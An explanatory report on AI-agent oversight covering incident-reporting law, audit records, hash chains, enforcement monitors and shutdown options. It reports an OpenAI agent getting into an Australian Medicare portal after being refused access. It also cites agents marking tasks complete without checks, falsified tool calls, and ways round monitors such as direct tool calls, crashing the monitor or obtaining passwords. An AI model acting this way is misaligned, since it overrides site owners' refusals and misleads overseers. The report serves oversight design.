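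SB 53's protection for whistleblowers is narrow, however. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers only certain harms that cause more than fifty deaths or more than a billion dollars in damage. The law also doesn't protect evaluation providers from retaliation, although outside evaluators may see problems that employees have reason to play down. An embedded evaluator's right to publish depends on its agreement with the company. A lower threshold would lead to more mistaken reports, but a confidential recipient could reject those without naming anyone in public. This makes the case for extending the protection to evaluators stronger than the case for letting anyone publish a suspicion.

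### What the law requires companies to report

SB 53 also requires companies themselves to report critical safety incidents. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the bill covers any developer of frontier models. Developers must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to law enforcement within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* gives loss of control and malicious misuse as examples of such incidents.

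The California Legislature's *SB 53* lets members of the public report incidents to the same office, and requires large developers to send it summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. From 2027, the office must report to the Legislature every year on the incidents it has reviewed, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the companies' own reports might not be open to the public, and that their consequences are unclear.

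Article 73 of the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, or in some cases to the EU's AI Office. The practical guide *EU AI Act serious incident reporting* gives a limit of 15 days, or less in severe cases. The European Commission's *Article 73* summary calls for immediate reports of deaths and widespread infringements. The provider must then investigate and assess the risk, and the authority must act within seven days of receiving the report. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73* shows that some providers need to report only one category of serious incident if other EU law already imposes an equivalent duty on them.

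The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) says the reporting duty is meant to warn authorities early about harmful patterns and to make providers accountable. Neither aim depends on telling the victim. Article 73 and SB 53 both require reports to go to public authorities, so an organisation whose computers an agent has entered may have to rely on other laws or on the company's goodwill to find out. The packaging firm would probably not have to report under either law, since it does not develop frontier models and buying boxes is unlikely to count as a high-risk use.

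### The Medicare portal case

In June 2026, OpenAI staff asked an internal agent to research public medical spending. An Australian website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, denied the agent access to some information, and the agent then found a way in. It saw aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

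Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* traces what happened next, using nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The dates are in Australian time.

| Period (2026) | What happened | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach, after reviewing billions of agent runs | Up to 54 days |
| 12 August to 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | At least 29 days |
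| 10 to 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute | 9 days |

ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reported that OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was reasonable, since a mistaken notice would have wasted the government's time. But OpenAI could have sent the facts it had and marked the rest as uncertain. Services Australia confirmed the weakness within four days of opening the email, though it had only one site to check and could work from OpenAI's description. The agency took the portal offline on 15 September. For at least 34 days after OpenAI documented the weakness, anyone else who found it could have used it.

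A 15-day limit that ran from the breach would have expired on 4 July, before OpenAI's review had found anything. A limit that ran from 12 August would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before the email. A company can obey a limit only if it starts at discovery, but such a limit gives the company no reason to search its records sooner. SB 53 also probably would not have covered the breach, because the law focuses on catastrophic harm and the breach did little damage.

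OpenAI also sent its message by a poor route, an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later during a daily sweep. Services Australia rated the incident "low" in impact. That was defensible as a measure of the data lost, but the agency gave little weight to the fact that an AI agent had broken into a government system after being refused. It therefore handled the case as an ordinary security weakness. On 19 September, when a representative of the minister asked whether anyone had involved the AI Safety Institute, the agency's head of cybersecurity replied that nobody had.

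Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay and the use of a public mailbox. He also said investigators would examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). But before the public knew about the breach, the agency's head of cybersecurity had said he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement.

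On 10 November, Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* said that AI companies would have to report immediately when their models "go rogue". But the recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published review creates no duty and sets no start date. Companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, but the government has not said how long they will have. Albanese said that national AI standards, due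 by the end of the year, would set out a proper way to notify the government.

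## What records does an observer keep, and can they be trusted?

OpenAI could document the Medicare breach in August because it still had records of what its agents had done in June. Many such records are technical logs, which software writes automatically and engineers use to find faults. A typical entry gives a time, a tool call and a result. An audit record, however, has to let someone who wasn't there work out who decided what, under which rule and on what evidence.

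For the packaging firm's afternoon order, a log might record only that the agent placed an order for £5,900 at 16:07 and that the call succeeded. An engineer can tell from this that the ordering system worked, but an auditor cannot tell whether the director had approved the order. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) describes the same gap in larger systems, where a trace may contain every call without showing which actions an agent took under a particular person's authority. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles or from people not exercising oversight, and that logs of inputs, outputs and errors miss these.

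### What it takes to reconstruct a decision

An auditor who wanted to reconstruct the afternoon order would need at least the following.

| Item | Entry for the afternoon order |
|---|---|
| Agent and model version | Purchasing agent 2.3, with the exact release of the model it ran on |
| Instruction | "Keep both warehouses in packaging this week" |
| Authority | The purchasing director's permission to spend up to £10,000 a day with one supplier |
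| Evidence seen | Requests from two warehouses, the supplier's quote and the morning's order |
| Proposed action | Order £5,900 of packaging |
| Rule version | Spending rules, version 7 |
| Result | The monitor held the order at 15:42; the supplier received it at 16:07 |
| Human decision | The director approved an exception at 16:05, because both warehouses were short |

The rule version is easy to forget. If the firm later raises the limit to £15,000, an auditor who checks the order against the new rules will see nothing that needed approval. Firms also tend to neglect the last row. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. Better proof includes the reviewer's name, what that person could decide, what triggered the review, how the case reached them and what happened.

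### How a hash chain reveals an alteration

The firm also needs to know that nobody has changed the record since it was written. Append-only storage allows new entries but blocks changes to old ones. This prevents accidental changes and changes by ordinary users, but an administrator can often get around it. A hash chain makes changes detectable but does not prevent them.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash. With a good function, such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. In a hash chain, each hash covers the new entry and the hash before it:

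*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the entry, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. SHA-256 is too long to work out by hand, so the table uses a toy version that multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the number in the entry, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. The chain starts from 0.

| Entry | Original | Hash | After the change | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
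| Morning order | 6,200 | 218 | 6,200 | 218 |
| Afternoon order | 5,900 | 694 | 3,800 | 588 |
| Approval at 16:05 | 1,605 | 188 | 1,605 | 890 |

Somebody has changed £5,900 to £3,800, so the day's total comes to exactly £10,000. If they leave the stored hashes alone, an auditor who recalculates them gets 588 where the record has 694. The hash of the approval no longer matches either, although nobody touched that entry. (The toy version would not stop a forger, who could add 997 to an amount and get the same remainder.)

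A more careful forger would also replace the stored hashes with 588 and 890, and the chain would then look sound. The only way to catch this is to compare the latest hash with a copy the forger could not reach, which would still be 188. For this reason, *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that auditors must still rely on the operator if the operator controls the append-only log. The firm could send the copy to a timestamping service, a public log or its outside accountants without revealing anything about the orders.

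A forger can still rewrite anything added since the last copy, so the time between copies matters. *Mandato* (2026) describes a design that checks agents' actions against signed instructions, periodically seals its records and has each seal timestamped. If an officially qualified provider timestamped the seals, EU law would presume that they had not been altered.

### Why a million entries need only 20 hashes

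To check that an old entry belongs to a long chain, an auditor may have to work through every entry after it. A Merkle tree shortens the job. Software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. To prove that one order is in the record, the firm supplies the neighbouring hash at each level. The auditor combines these step by step with the order's own hash and compares the result with the root. Each level halves the number of hashes, so a proof for 1,000,000 entries needs about 20 (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). With SHA-256 that proof is 640 bytes, and doubling the record adds one more hash to it.

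*Right to History* (2026) uses such a tree for agents' records, and also to prove that a later version of a record still begins with the whole of an earlier one. The packaging firm could use one to prove to its supplier that an order was on record without revealing the others. But the firm should add a random number to each entry before hashing it, or the supplier could guess likely amounts for a neighbouring order until one produced the right hash.

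### What an unaltered record cannot prove

If the agent places another order through a route that writes nothing to the record, every hash will still match. The hashes will also match if the agent writes that both warehouses asked for boxes when neither did, because a hash can only show whether an entry was changed after the agent wrote it.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives a short proof of the first point. If a company leaves a forbidden action out of its record, the omission changes neither the signed entries nor the outside copy of the hash, so checking them cannot show that the agent kept to the rules. The paper also cites a test in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in agents' records. A hash chain over the agent software's own log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. The sample is small, but a larger one would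 not change the hash chain's result, which follows from how the method works.

Proving a breach is therefore easier than proving there was none. One authentic record of an order over the limit is enough to show a breach, if the list of approvals is complete. To show that the agent never broke the limit, the firm needs independent records in which any forbidden order would have appeared. It already has the supplier's confirmations and the bank's payments. A payment with no matching order in the observer's log would show that the log is incomplete. This check doesn't work for actions that are recorded nowhere else, such as reading a confidential file.

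Designers of these systems make different claims about whether the record is complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) excludes completeness from its goals and promises only to protect the events it receives. *Mandato* claims that an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator, but this can hold only for calls that pass through Mandato's own checkpoint. In the Hugging Face case, a hash chain would not have restored the missing agent activity, and it would have preserved the falsified tool calls along with the real ones.

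### AgentBound's signed receipts

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes AgentBound, a system that checks each action before the agent takes it and issues a signed receipt for the decision. AgentBound checks the action against the agent's authority, the owner's rules for the agent's behaviour, and the receiving site's description of what the action does and whether anyone can undo it. Each check produces a verdict, and AgentBound applies the strictest one. The receipt lists the action, the exact version of each document consulted, the separate verdicts and the outcome. The agent signs the receipt, and AgentBound then signs the receipt and the agent's signature together, so changing either would invalidate AgentBound's signature.

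An auditor can later fetch the same versions of the documents and run the check again, which should give the same answer even if the firm has since changed its rules. A matching answer shows that the system applied the rules correctly, but not that the rules were good or that the facts the agent supplied were true.

In the paper's example, an advertising agent wants to launch a campaign. It has the authority to do so, but the owner's rules call for a review, so the receipt lists human approval as a requirement. The receipt has no field for who approved the launch or why, so the packaging firm would have to record that elsewhere. Kaul and colleagues have designed a benchmark for AgentBound but report no results from it yet. They assume that every important action passes through the check, that nobody has stolen the signing keys and that the receipts go into tamper-evident storage.

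### Soei's evidence records

Soei (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) is a read-only observer of coding agents that stores its evidence in a hash chain. It treats an agent's report that a task is finished as a claim, and looks for separate evidence, such as a test that ran after the last edit. Khan and Kumar K S tested a prototype on 45 real sessions between one developer and the coding agent in VS Code Copilot, from April to October 2026.

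| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Size of the record | 15.2 MB, or 20% of the raw transcripts |
| Time to check the whole chain of 42,398 events | 0.34 seconds |
| Edits that the agent requested but that never succeeded | 40 of 3,548 |
| Code-editing episodes with no check after the last edit | 23.4% (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%) |
| Tasks the agent marked as complete after editing, without a check in between | 186 of 322 |

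The failed edits show why a record needs results as well as requests. In a log of requests alone, about one in 90 of the edits listed would never have happened. The last two rows show that an agent's claim to have finished its work is weak evidence that it has. But the figures come from a single developer, and any testing they did outside the agent would not appear. The prototype also detects only that a check ran, not whether the code passed.

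There is less evidence on integrity. The tamper test changed one entry in the middle of the record, and the chain revealed the change, as any working hash chain would. The test did not cover missing events.

Soei's record is small partly because it leaves out prompts, messages, commands and file contents. An auditor could use it to establish what the agent did and when, but not what the developer asked for or what reasons the agent gave. AgentBound's receipts cover authority and rules better but contain less about what happened afterwards. To reconstruct the whole packaging decision, the firm would need both kinds of record and somewhere to keep the content Soei leaves out.

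### The record-keeping duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires such records only for high-risk systems. These include recruitment agents that screen CVs and finance agents that assess creditworthiness, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026). Three articles of the Act set the main duties.

| Article | Who must comply | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers, who develop the system | Build it so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
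| 19 | Providers | Keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployers, who use the system | Keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months |

According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the retention period for logs must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws, especially data protection law, can change it. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the documents financial law already requires. The law firm Taylor Wessing lists the same six-month minimum among providers' duties.

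*Article 12* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) mostly describes what the logs are for, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in use. It sets minimum contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must give the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Article 12 doesn't mention hash chains or any other protection against alteration. Two standards on logging, prEN 18229-1 and prEN ISO/IEC 24970, may supply more detail, but Nannini and colleagues described both as drafts in early 2026.

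The EU postponed these duties in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites delays in the standards and in setting up national authorities. The change took effect on 27 July, six days before many of the duties would have begun, National Law Review reported. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses in Annex III of the Act, including recruitment, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and machinery, they apply from 2 August 2028.

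### How much to keep, and for how long

The data protection site datenschutz notizen calls the six months a baseline for planning how long to keep data. Some investigations take longer. If OpenAI had kept its records for exactly six months, its records of the Medicare breach would have expired on 19 December, less than six weeks after the Australian government accepted the review's recommendations. But EU data protection law forbids keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires, so a firm cannot keep everything in case it proves useful.

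The volume of data also limits what an observer can record. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, describe a bank whose agents sign up new clients. If the bank logged every model call, reasoning step and message between agents, storing and processing the data would become impractical, and other companies would hold some of it. They suggest recording high-stakes work in more detail, and point out that network engineers often log only one packet of data in 1,000. Sampling is useful for spotting trends, but a sample is poor evidence about a single decision. A random one-in-1,000 sample would have about a one-in-a-million chance of containing both packaging orders.

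In Soei's figures, the records of five months of one developer's work fitted into 15 MB without the content. A better compromise may therefore be for the packaging firm to keep a short entry for every action and store the full prompts, reasoning and documents only for large orders, exceptions and alerts. The firm would lose some evidence, because an order that looked routine may later turn out to have been part of a fraud.

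Keeping full records also creates a security risk. Khan and Kumar K S found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 raw records from 16 of the 45 sessions. Agents had repeated secrets in their own messages and put them into commands. An intruder who got into such a store might also gain access to other systems. Soei's record contained no matches, because the software filters what it receives before storing anything. Trade secrets are harder to filter. If the agent's reasoning includes the highest price the firm would pay for boxes, the supplier would benefit from seeing it, but an auditor may need it to judge the order.

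*Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of each event by default and lets the firm disclose events one at a time. The firm can also keep the contents outside the chain and store only their hash in it. It can then delete personal data when the retention period ends without breaking the chain, although nobody can check afterwards what the deleted entry contained.

### Who may read, delete or freeze a record

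The person with the most reason to delete a record is often the one whose decision it documents. If the purchasing director had told the agent to split orders, the director should not be able to remove the evidence. For the packaging firm, a sensible division of powers would be:

| Who | Read | Delete | Freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent | No | No | No |
| Monitor | What its checks require | No, it can only add entries | Yes, until a person reviews the case |
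| Purchasing director | Records of the director's own agent | No | Yes |
| Internal auditor | Yes, with a stated reason | No | Yes |
| Records manager | Dates and categories, not contents | Yes, when the period ends and no freeze applies | Carries it out |
| Regulator or court | What the law allows | Can order it where the law allows | Can order it where the law allows |

Freezing a record means suspending its scheduled deletion, usually because of an investigation or a lawsuit. Several people can have this power because a mistaken freeze does little more than use extra storage, whereas a record deleted by mistake may be lost permanently. Lifting a freeze should require somebody with no part in the case, such as the firm's lawyer. The firm should also log who reads the records, since an employee could otherwise browse them unnoticed for prices or gossip.

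The law overrides some of these choices. Under Article 26, deployers of high-risk systems must cooperate with the authorities. Police who use AI to identify a suspect from recorded footage must document each use and give that documentation, without sensitive operational details, to the market surveillance and data protection authorities on request. They generally need authorisation from a judicial authority, or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and subject to judicial review. If that authority refuses, they must stop and delete the personal data linked to that use. An internal freeze on deletion does not cancel that duty, so before a firm or police force keeps any record past its normal deletion date, its lawyers need to check whether the law requires deleting it.

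## What can a monitor enforce, and what can no monitor enforce?

A monitor can refuse an action only if it gets the agent's request before the tool does. Even a perfect record of the afternoon order would not stop the supplier from receiving it. The technical difference between recording and blocking can be small. In an experiment on AI models' tool calls, *Mind the GAP* (2026) applies the same rules in two modes. In "observe" mode, software checks every call and logs violations but never intervenes. In "enforce" mode, it blocks forbidden calls and sends the model a denial. Until then, the model has received no sign that any rules apply.

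### From request to permission

Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, describes an enforcement point that every action with outside effects must pass through. Adapted to the afternoon order, it would work like this:

1. **Proposed action.** The agent asks to order £5,900 of packaging. Software rewrites the request in a standard form that gives the actor, the operation, the supplier and the amount. The agent then cannot get round a rule by writing "purchase" instead of "order".
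2. **Identity and authority.** The software checks that the request comes from the purchasing agent and that the director has authorised the agent to buy packaging.
3. **Rule.** It adds the morning's £6,200 and compares £12,100 with the £10,000 limit.
4. **Decision.** It can permit, defer or deny the order. Here it defers, and the order waits for the director.
5. **Execution.** If the director approves, the software adds the approval to its data and runs the rule again. It then issues a signed permission for this exact order, with an expiry time. The ordering system rejects any order without one.
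6. **Record.** The software stores the request, the rule version and the decision. Faramesh does this before the action, so evidence of what the supplier received has to come from elsewhere.

These steps took a median of about 2 milliseconds on a single workstation, which is fast enough for a purchase. The evidence on evasion is less clear because two of the results are hard to reconcile. Fatmi reports that none of 10,000 direct calls to a tool got through, but also reports 99.87% coverage with bypass attempts switched on. By the paper's own formula, that means about 13 in 10,000 attempts ran without a valid permission. Both results come from the developer's tests of a prototype.

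An enforcement point also has to be unavoidable. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) calls compliance "voluntary" if the agent itself calls the monitor and can skip the call, and argues that only enforced compliance gives guarantees. An agent that can run code might write a program that contacts the supplier directly. A firm that rents its agent from another company may receive only logs and have nowhere to put a checkpoint.

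### When the monitor fails

When a monitor crashes or loses its connection, a system that "fails closed" refuses every action, while one that "fails open" allows every action. Faramesh fails closed. In 200 tests with a timeout or a forced shutdown, it denied or deferred every action.

Failing closed protects better against bad orders, but it can cost more. Suppose the purchasing monitor is down for an hour, and the agent would normally place 20 orders in that time. If one order in 1,000 is improper and loses the firm £2,000, letting all 20 through (failing open) costs an average of £40. If each delayed order costs £50, holding all 20 (failing closed) costs £1,000. This calculation doesn't apply if someone crashed the monitor in order to place a bad order, because improper orders are then no longer rare. Failing closed removes that reason to crash the monitor, but it also lets an attacker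 stop all purchasing by crashing it.

As a compromise, the firm can let the agent keep making small purchases with a prepaid card that holds £1,000. The bank enforces that limit while the monitor is down, so the firm cannot lose more than the balance. Refusing everything can also leave a task half done. If the agent has cancelled one supplier's contract and the monitor fails before the agent signs the next, the warehouse has no supplier.

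### Three £4,000 orders

A working monitor can still apply the wrong rule. If a programmer applied the £10,000 limit to each order instead of the day's total, the monitor would allow the agent to place three orders of £4,000 with one supplier in a day.

| Order | Check on each order | Day's total if allowed | Check on the running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, £4,000 | Permit | £4,000 | Permit |
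| Second, £4,000 | Permit | £8,000 | Permit |
| Third, £4,000 | Permit | £12,000 | Refuse |

To enforce the running-total rule, a monitor needs to store only one extra thing, the amount already ordered from each supplier that day. But many products don't store this kind of information. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) finds that the defences supplied with agents mostly check single calls or prompts.

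The running total can also go wrong if the second and third orders arrive together, because both checks may read a total of £4,000, calculate £8,000 and permit the order. The software therefore has to reserve the money in the same step as it gives permission. Faramesh updates spending totals only after giving permission, and Fatmi concedes that removing such timing errors completely would mean locking shared data. In one test, a million duplicate requests for a single action produced no double execution, but the test did not involve different orders drawing on one budget. Protection against duplicates can also treat three genuine £4,000 orders as copies unless each has its own order number.

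A total that resets at midnight would also let the agent spend £10,000 at 23:59 and another £10,000 two minutes later. A rolling 24-hour total prevents this.

Software can search for some gaps before the rules go live. *Tether* (2026) takes a set of rules, a starting state and a description of a bad state, such as a total above £10,000. A language model then tries either to prove that no permitted sequence of actions leads to the bad state or to find one that does. A separate program, Lean, checks the proof, so the firm need not trust the model's reasoning. Such a search is useful because realistic rule sets get complicated. The one in Tether's experiments has 24 rules, seven of them just to protect secrets. But a proof covers only the actions that the rules describe, so it would not reveal that the agent can also use a company credit card.

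### Giving each rule a probability

Kaptein and colleagues offer a general way to write rules on sequences. Each rule is a function

π(*A*, *P*, *s*\*, Σ) → [0, 1],

where *A* is the agent, *P* is the path (the steps it has taken so far), *s*\* is the action it proposes, and Σ is information shared across agents. The result is the probability that the action would break the rule. For the three £4,000 orders, the running-total rule gives 0, 0 and 1. If two agents buy from the same supplier, the total has to be in Σ, because neither agent's path contains the other's orders. Ordinary access control is a special case that ignores the path and asks only whether this agent may take this type of action.

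Some rules give a probability between 0 and 1. The framework combines them into the chance that the action breaks at least one rule:

*v* = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…

If one rule gives a 30% chance that the agent split an order on purpose and another gives a 20% chance that it favoured a supplier, the combined score is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44%. This assumes that the two violations are independent. The true figure could be as low as 30% if the second violation occurs only with the first, or as high as 50% if they never occur together. Each added rule also raises the score, even if the probability it gives is small. Ten rules that each give 5% produce a combined score of about 40%, even if the agent has done nothing unusual.

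The individual numbers need checking too. One of the paper's example rules, meant to stop data leaks, divides the sensitivity of the most secret data the agent has read by the highest level on the scale. Nobody has shown that this score matches how often leaks occur, though it may be a sensible warning. The paper lists calibration as an open problem and reports no experiments, and two of its three authors work for Kyvvu, an AI governance company. More practically, it suggests that firms set a limit on expected violations and get as much useful work as possible within it, since a monitor that blocks everything also stops all useful work.

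### Schneider's theorem

There is a formal limit on what any monitor of this kind can do, however good its rules. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considers a monitor that follows a program's steps and halts the program if the next step would break a rule. The monitor knows what has happened in this run. It does not know what the program will do later, or what it would have done in other circumstances. Schneider shows that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

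- Each run obeys or breaks the rule on its own, whatever happens in other runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- Every violation shows after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call such rules safety properties, and sum them up as "nothing bad ever happens". The term covers any rule with this form, including one about the font on an invoice. In symbols, if *G* is the set of permitted runs and σ is a run outside it, there must be some step *i* such that

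σ[..*i*]τ ∉ *G* for every continuation τ,

where σ[..*i*] means the first *i* steps of σ.

The second condition holds because the monitor has no information about future steps. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot let a run reach a state that breaks the rule and rely on a later step to correct it. The third holds because a monitor that has to act during a run can use only the steps taken so far.

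"The day's total must never exceed £10,000" meets all three conditions. Once a third £4,000 order brings the total to £12,000, the run has broken the rule, and cancelling the order afterwards does not change that. Basin et al. (2012) give access rules that depend on past actions as another example. In practice the monitor can refuse the order and let the agent continue instead of halting it, since Schneider shows that allowing both responses does not enlarge the set of enforceable rules.

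Monitors cannot enforce every safety property. If a supplier must have an answer within 24 hours, a monitor can detect a missed deadline, but it cannot prevent one by halting the agent. Using probabilities does not remove the limits on enforcement either. A monitor can enforce "refuse any order with a score above 50%", because the score depends only on the steps so far. But that rule differs from "never split an order on purpose", and an agent can break either one without breaking the other.

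### What suppressing and inserting add

A monitor can enforce more rules if it can edit the agent's actions. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, study "edit automata", which can suppress an action or insert one. They require these monitors to be sound, meaning that their output always obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that they preserve runs that already obey it.

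Suppose every packaging order needs a matching delivery booking. An order alone breaks the rule, but a later booking repairs the violation, so the rule is not a safety property. A monitor that can only halt the agent would have to stop it at the order, before it could book. An edit automaton can withhold the order, make it look to the agent as if the order went through, and release both actions once the agent books delivery. Without a booking, the supplier doesn't receive the order. Databases handle transactions in much the same way.

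Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce every "infinite renewal property" that a computer can check and that an empty run satisfies. Under such a property, an endless run is valid exactly when the run so far is valid at infinitely many points. The delivery rule is an infinite renewal property because the records are in order after each completed pair. Every safety property is one too. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) builds on these results in its theory of how to enforce rules on tool-using agents.

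Putting an order on hold is a form of suppression, but a firm would usually tell the agent about it. Otherwise the agent might believe the order had gone through and promise the boxes to a warehouse.

Both results depend on assumptions that a real purchasing system may not meet. The last two in the table matter only for editing.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The monitor receives every relevant action | The agent pays with a company card that the monitor does not cover |
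| The agent cannot alter the monitor | The agent obtains the password for changing limits |
| The monitor can stop the action | The supplier's own system reorders boxes automatically |
| The monitor has enough memory | Rarely a problem here, since each supplier needs one running total |
| Withholding an action does not change its effect | The quoted price expires while the order waits |
| The monitor can perform the action it inserts | It has no key to the firm's bank account |

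Withholding an action can change what happens next. If a monitor only pretends to send an email to a supplier, the supplier will not reply, so the monitor cannot wait for the reply before deciding whether to send the email.

### Three demands that halting cannot settle

The purchasing firm might reasonably want to pay every supplier, keep its budget secret and make only good deals. A monitor that can only halt the agent cannot guarantee any of these, and the reason is different for each.

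A monitor cannot enforce the rule that **every supplier is eventually paid**. A supplier that is still unpaid in March may be paid in April, so no finite record proves a violation. Halting the agent would only ensure that it never pays. Schneider makes the same point about a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else before delivering, but it cannot make the seller deliver.

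Editing helps if the agent deals with one supplier at a time, since the monitor can treat the order and the payment as a single transaction, but it fails when debts overlap. Suppose the agent orders from A, orders from B, pays A, orders from C, pays B, orders from D, pays C, and so on without end. Every supplier gets paid, but after the first order the firm always owes someone money. A monitor that waited for all debts to be paid would hold back every order forever. Ligatti and colleagues use this pattern to show that edit automata cannot enforce "whatever is opened is eventually closed" for two or more resources. A 30-day deadline would at least make violations visible, and a monitor with access to the bank could pay on day 29, though this would give the monitor a lot of power.

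**A monitor that sees only one run can't enforce a rule that an agent's orders must reveal nothing about a secret budget.** Suppose the budget is £9,000 and the agent orders £8,900 of boxes. One agent might order that amount whatever the budget, because the warehouses need it. Another might always spend £100 less than its budget. The two runs are identical, but only the second agent's orders reveal the budget. To tell the agents apart, the monitor would need to know what each would order with a different budget, such as £15,000, and it can't observe that in this run.

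Rules that compare several runs are called hyperproperties. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) concludes that guardrails which monitor an AI agent one run at a time cannot enforce hyperproperties. The firm could instead test copies of the agent with different budgets and everything else the same. Different orders would expose a leak, but matching orders would not prove that there is none. The firm could also adopt a stricter rule that a monitor can enforce, such as allowing only order sizes that were fixed before anyone set the budget. This would also block some harmless orders.

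**The deal is good for the firm.** No theorem about enforcement applies to this rule yet, because nobody has said exactly which orders break it. Whether £5,900 of packaging is a good deal depends on next month's sales, the supplier's reliability and what else the firm could do with the money. The firm could require three quotes and a price within 5% of the lowest. A monitor could enforce those requirements exactly without judging whether the deal is good, so the firm could still end up with cheap boxes that fall apart in the rain.

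### Is watching enough to govern?

Fatmi argues that watching agents cannot replace authorising their actions. He writes that "Observability cannot refuse execution" and that reacting afterwards does not substitute for prevention. This is right for actions that nobody can undo, such as emailing the secret budget to a supplier.

But people also govern by punishing violations and repairing the damage. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on robots, draws on an older distinction between "regimentation", which blocks a forbidden action, and "sanctioning", which penalises it afterwards. A penalty deters someone who weighs gains against losses if the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the gain. If a manager gains £2,000 by setting up an agent to split orders, and reviewers catch one case in five, the penalty has to exceed £10,000. Better records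 raise the chance of detection, so a smaller penalty is enough.

This reasoning applies to managers, developers and suppliers. Experiments are needed to show whether the prospect of detection changes how an AI agent behaves. *Mind the GAP* cannot show this, because its observe mode hides the monitoring from the model.

Correction works even if nothing deters the agent, provided that somebody can undo the action. If the supplier charges £50 to cancel, a reviewer who finds the third £4,000 order that evening can cancel it and limit the loss to £50.

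Some evidence also suggests that a check before the action is not enough. Qin and colleagues tested their system in 1,000 simulated robot trials. It intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions, and rival systems with a check beforehand did equally well. But when conditions changed during a task, the rivals detected none of the resulting violations, while the new system detected 61.3% and cut the share of unsafe runs that continued from 100% to 22.2%. These are the designers' own simulations, and they support continued observation after permission but not observation alone, because the system could also interrupt the robots.

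Fatmi's paper allows for this. Faramesh has a "shadow" mode, which decides whether each action should go ahead and records the decision without enforcing it. Fatmi also concedes that "blocking may be optional, but decision capture is not". He fairly objects that ordinary logs do not show why an action was allowed, but a proper audit record shows this without blocking anything. For boxes that the supplier will take back, a good record and a director who reads it that evening may be enough, but the firm needs a monitor that can block the agent from sending anyone the firm's bank password.

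## When may an observer stop an agent, and who authorises a shutdown?

If the monitor blocks an email that contains the firm's bank password, the agent still has the password and may try to send it another way. The firm can choose from five kinds of stop, which differ in what they end and how easy they are to undo.

| Stop | What it ends | How the firm undoes it | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
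| Hold an action | One tool call, which waits for review | Release the call | The supplier's price expires |
| Pause an agent | The agent's next steps; its memory and place in the task remain | Let it continue | Other agents wait for its work |
| Revoke credentials | The agent's access to particular tools | Issue new credentials | Other software that uses the same credentials stops working |
| Isolate a system | The machine's network connections | Reconnect the machine after a check | Harmless work on the same machine stops too |
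| Shut down | The agent, its helpers, credentials and pending actions | Start again, possibly without the agent's memory | Tasks stay half done, and evidence in memory may disappear |

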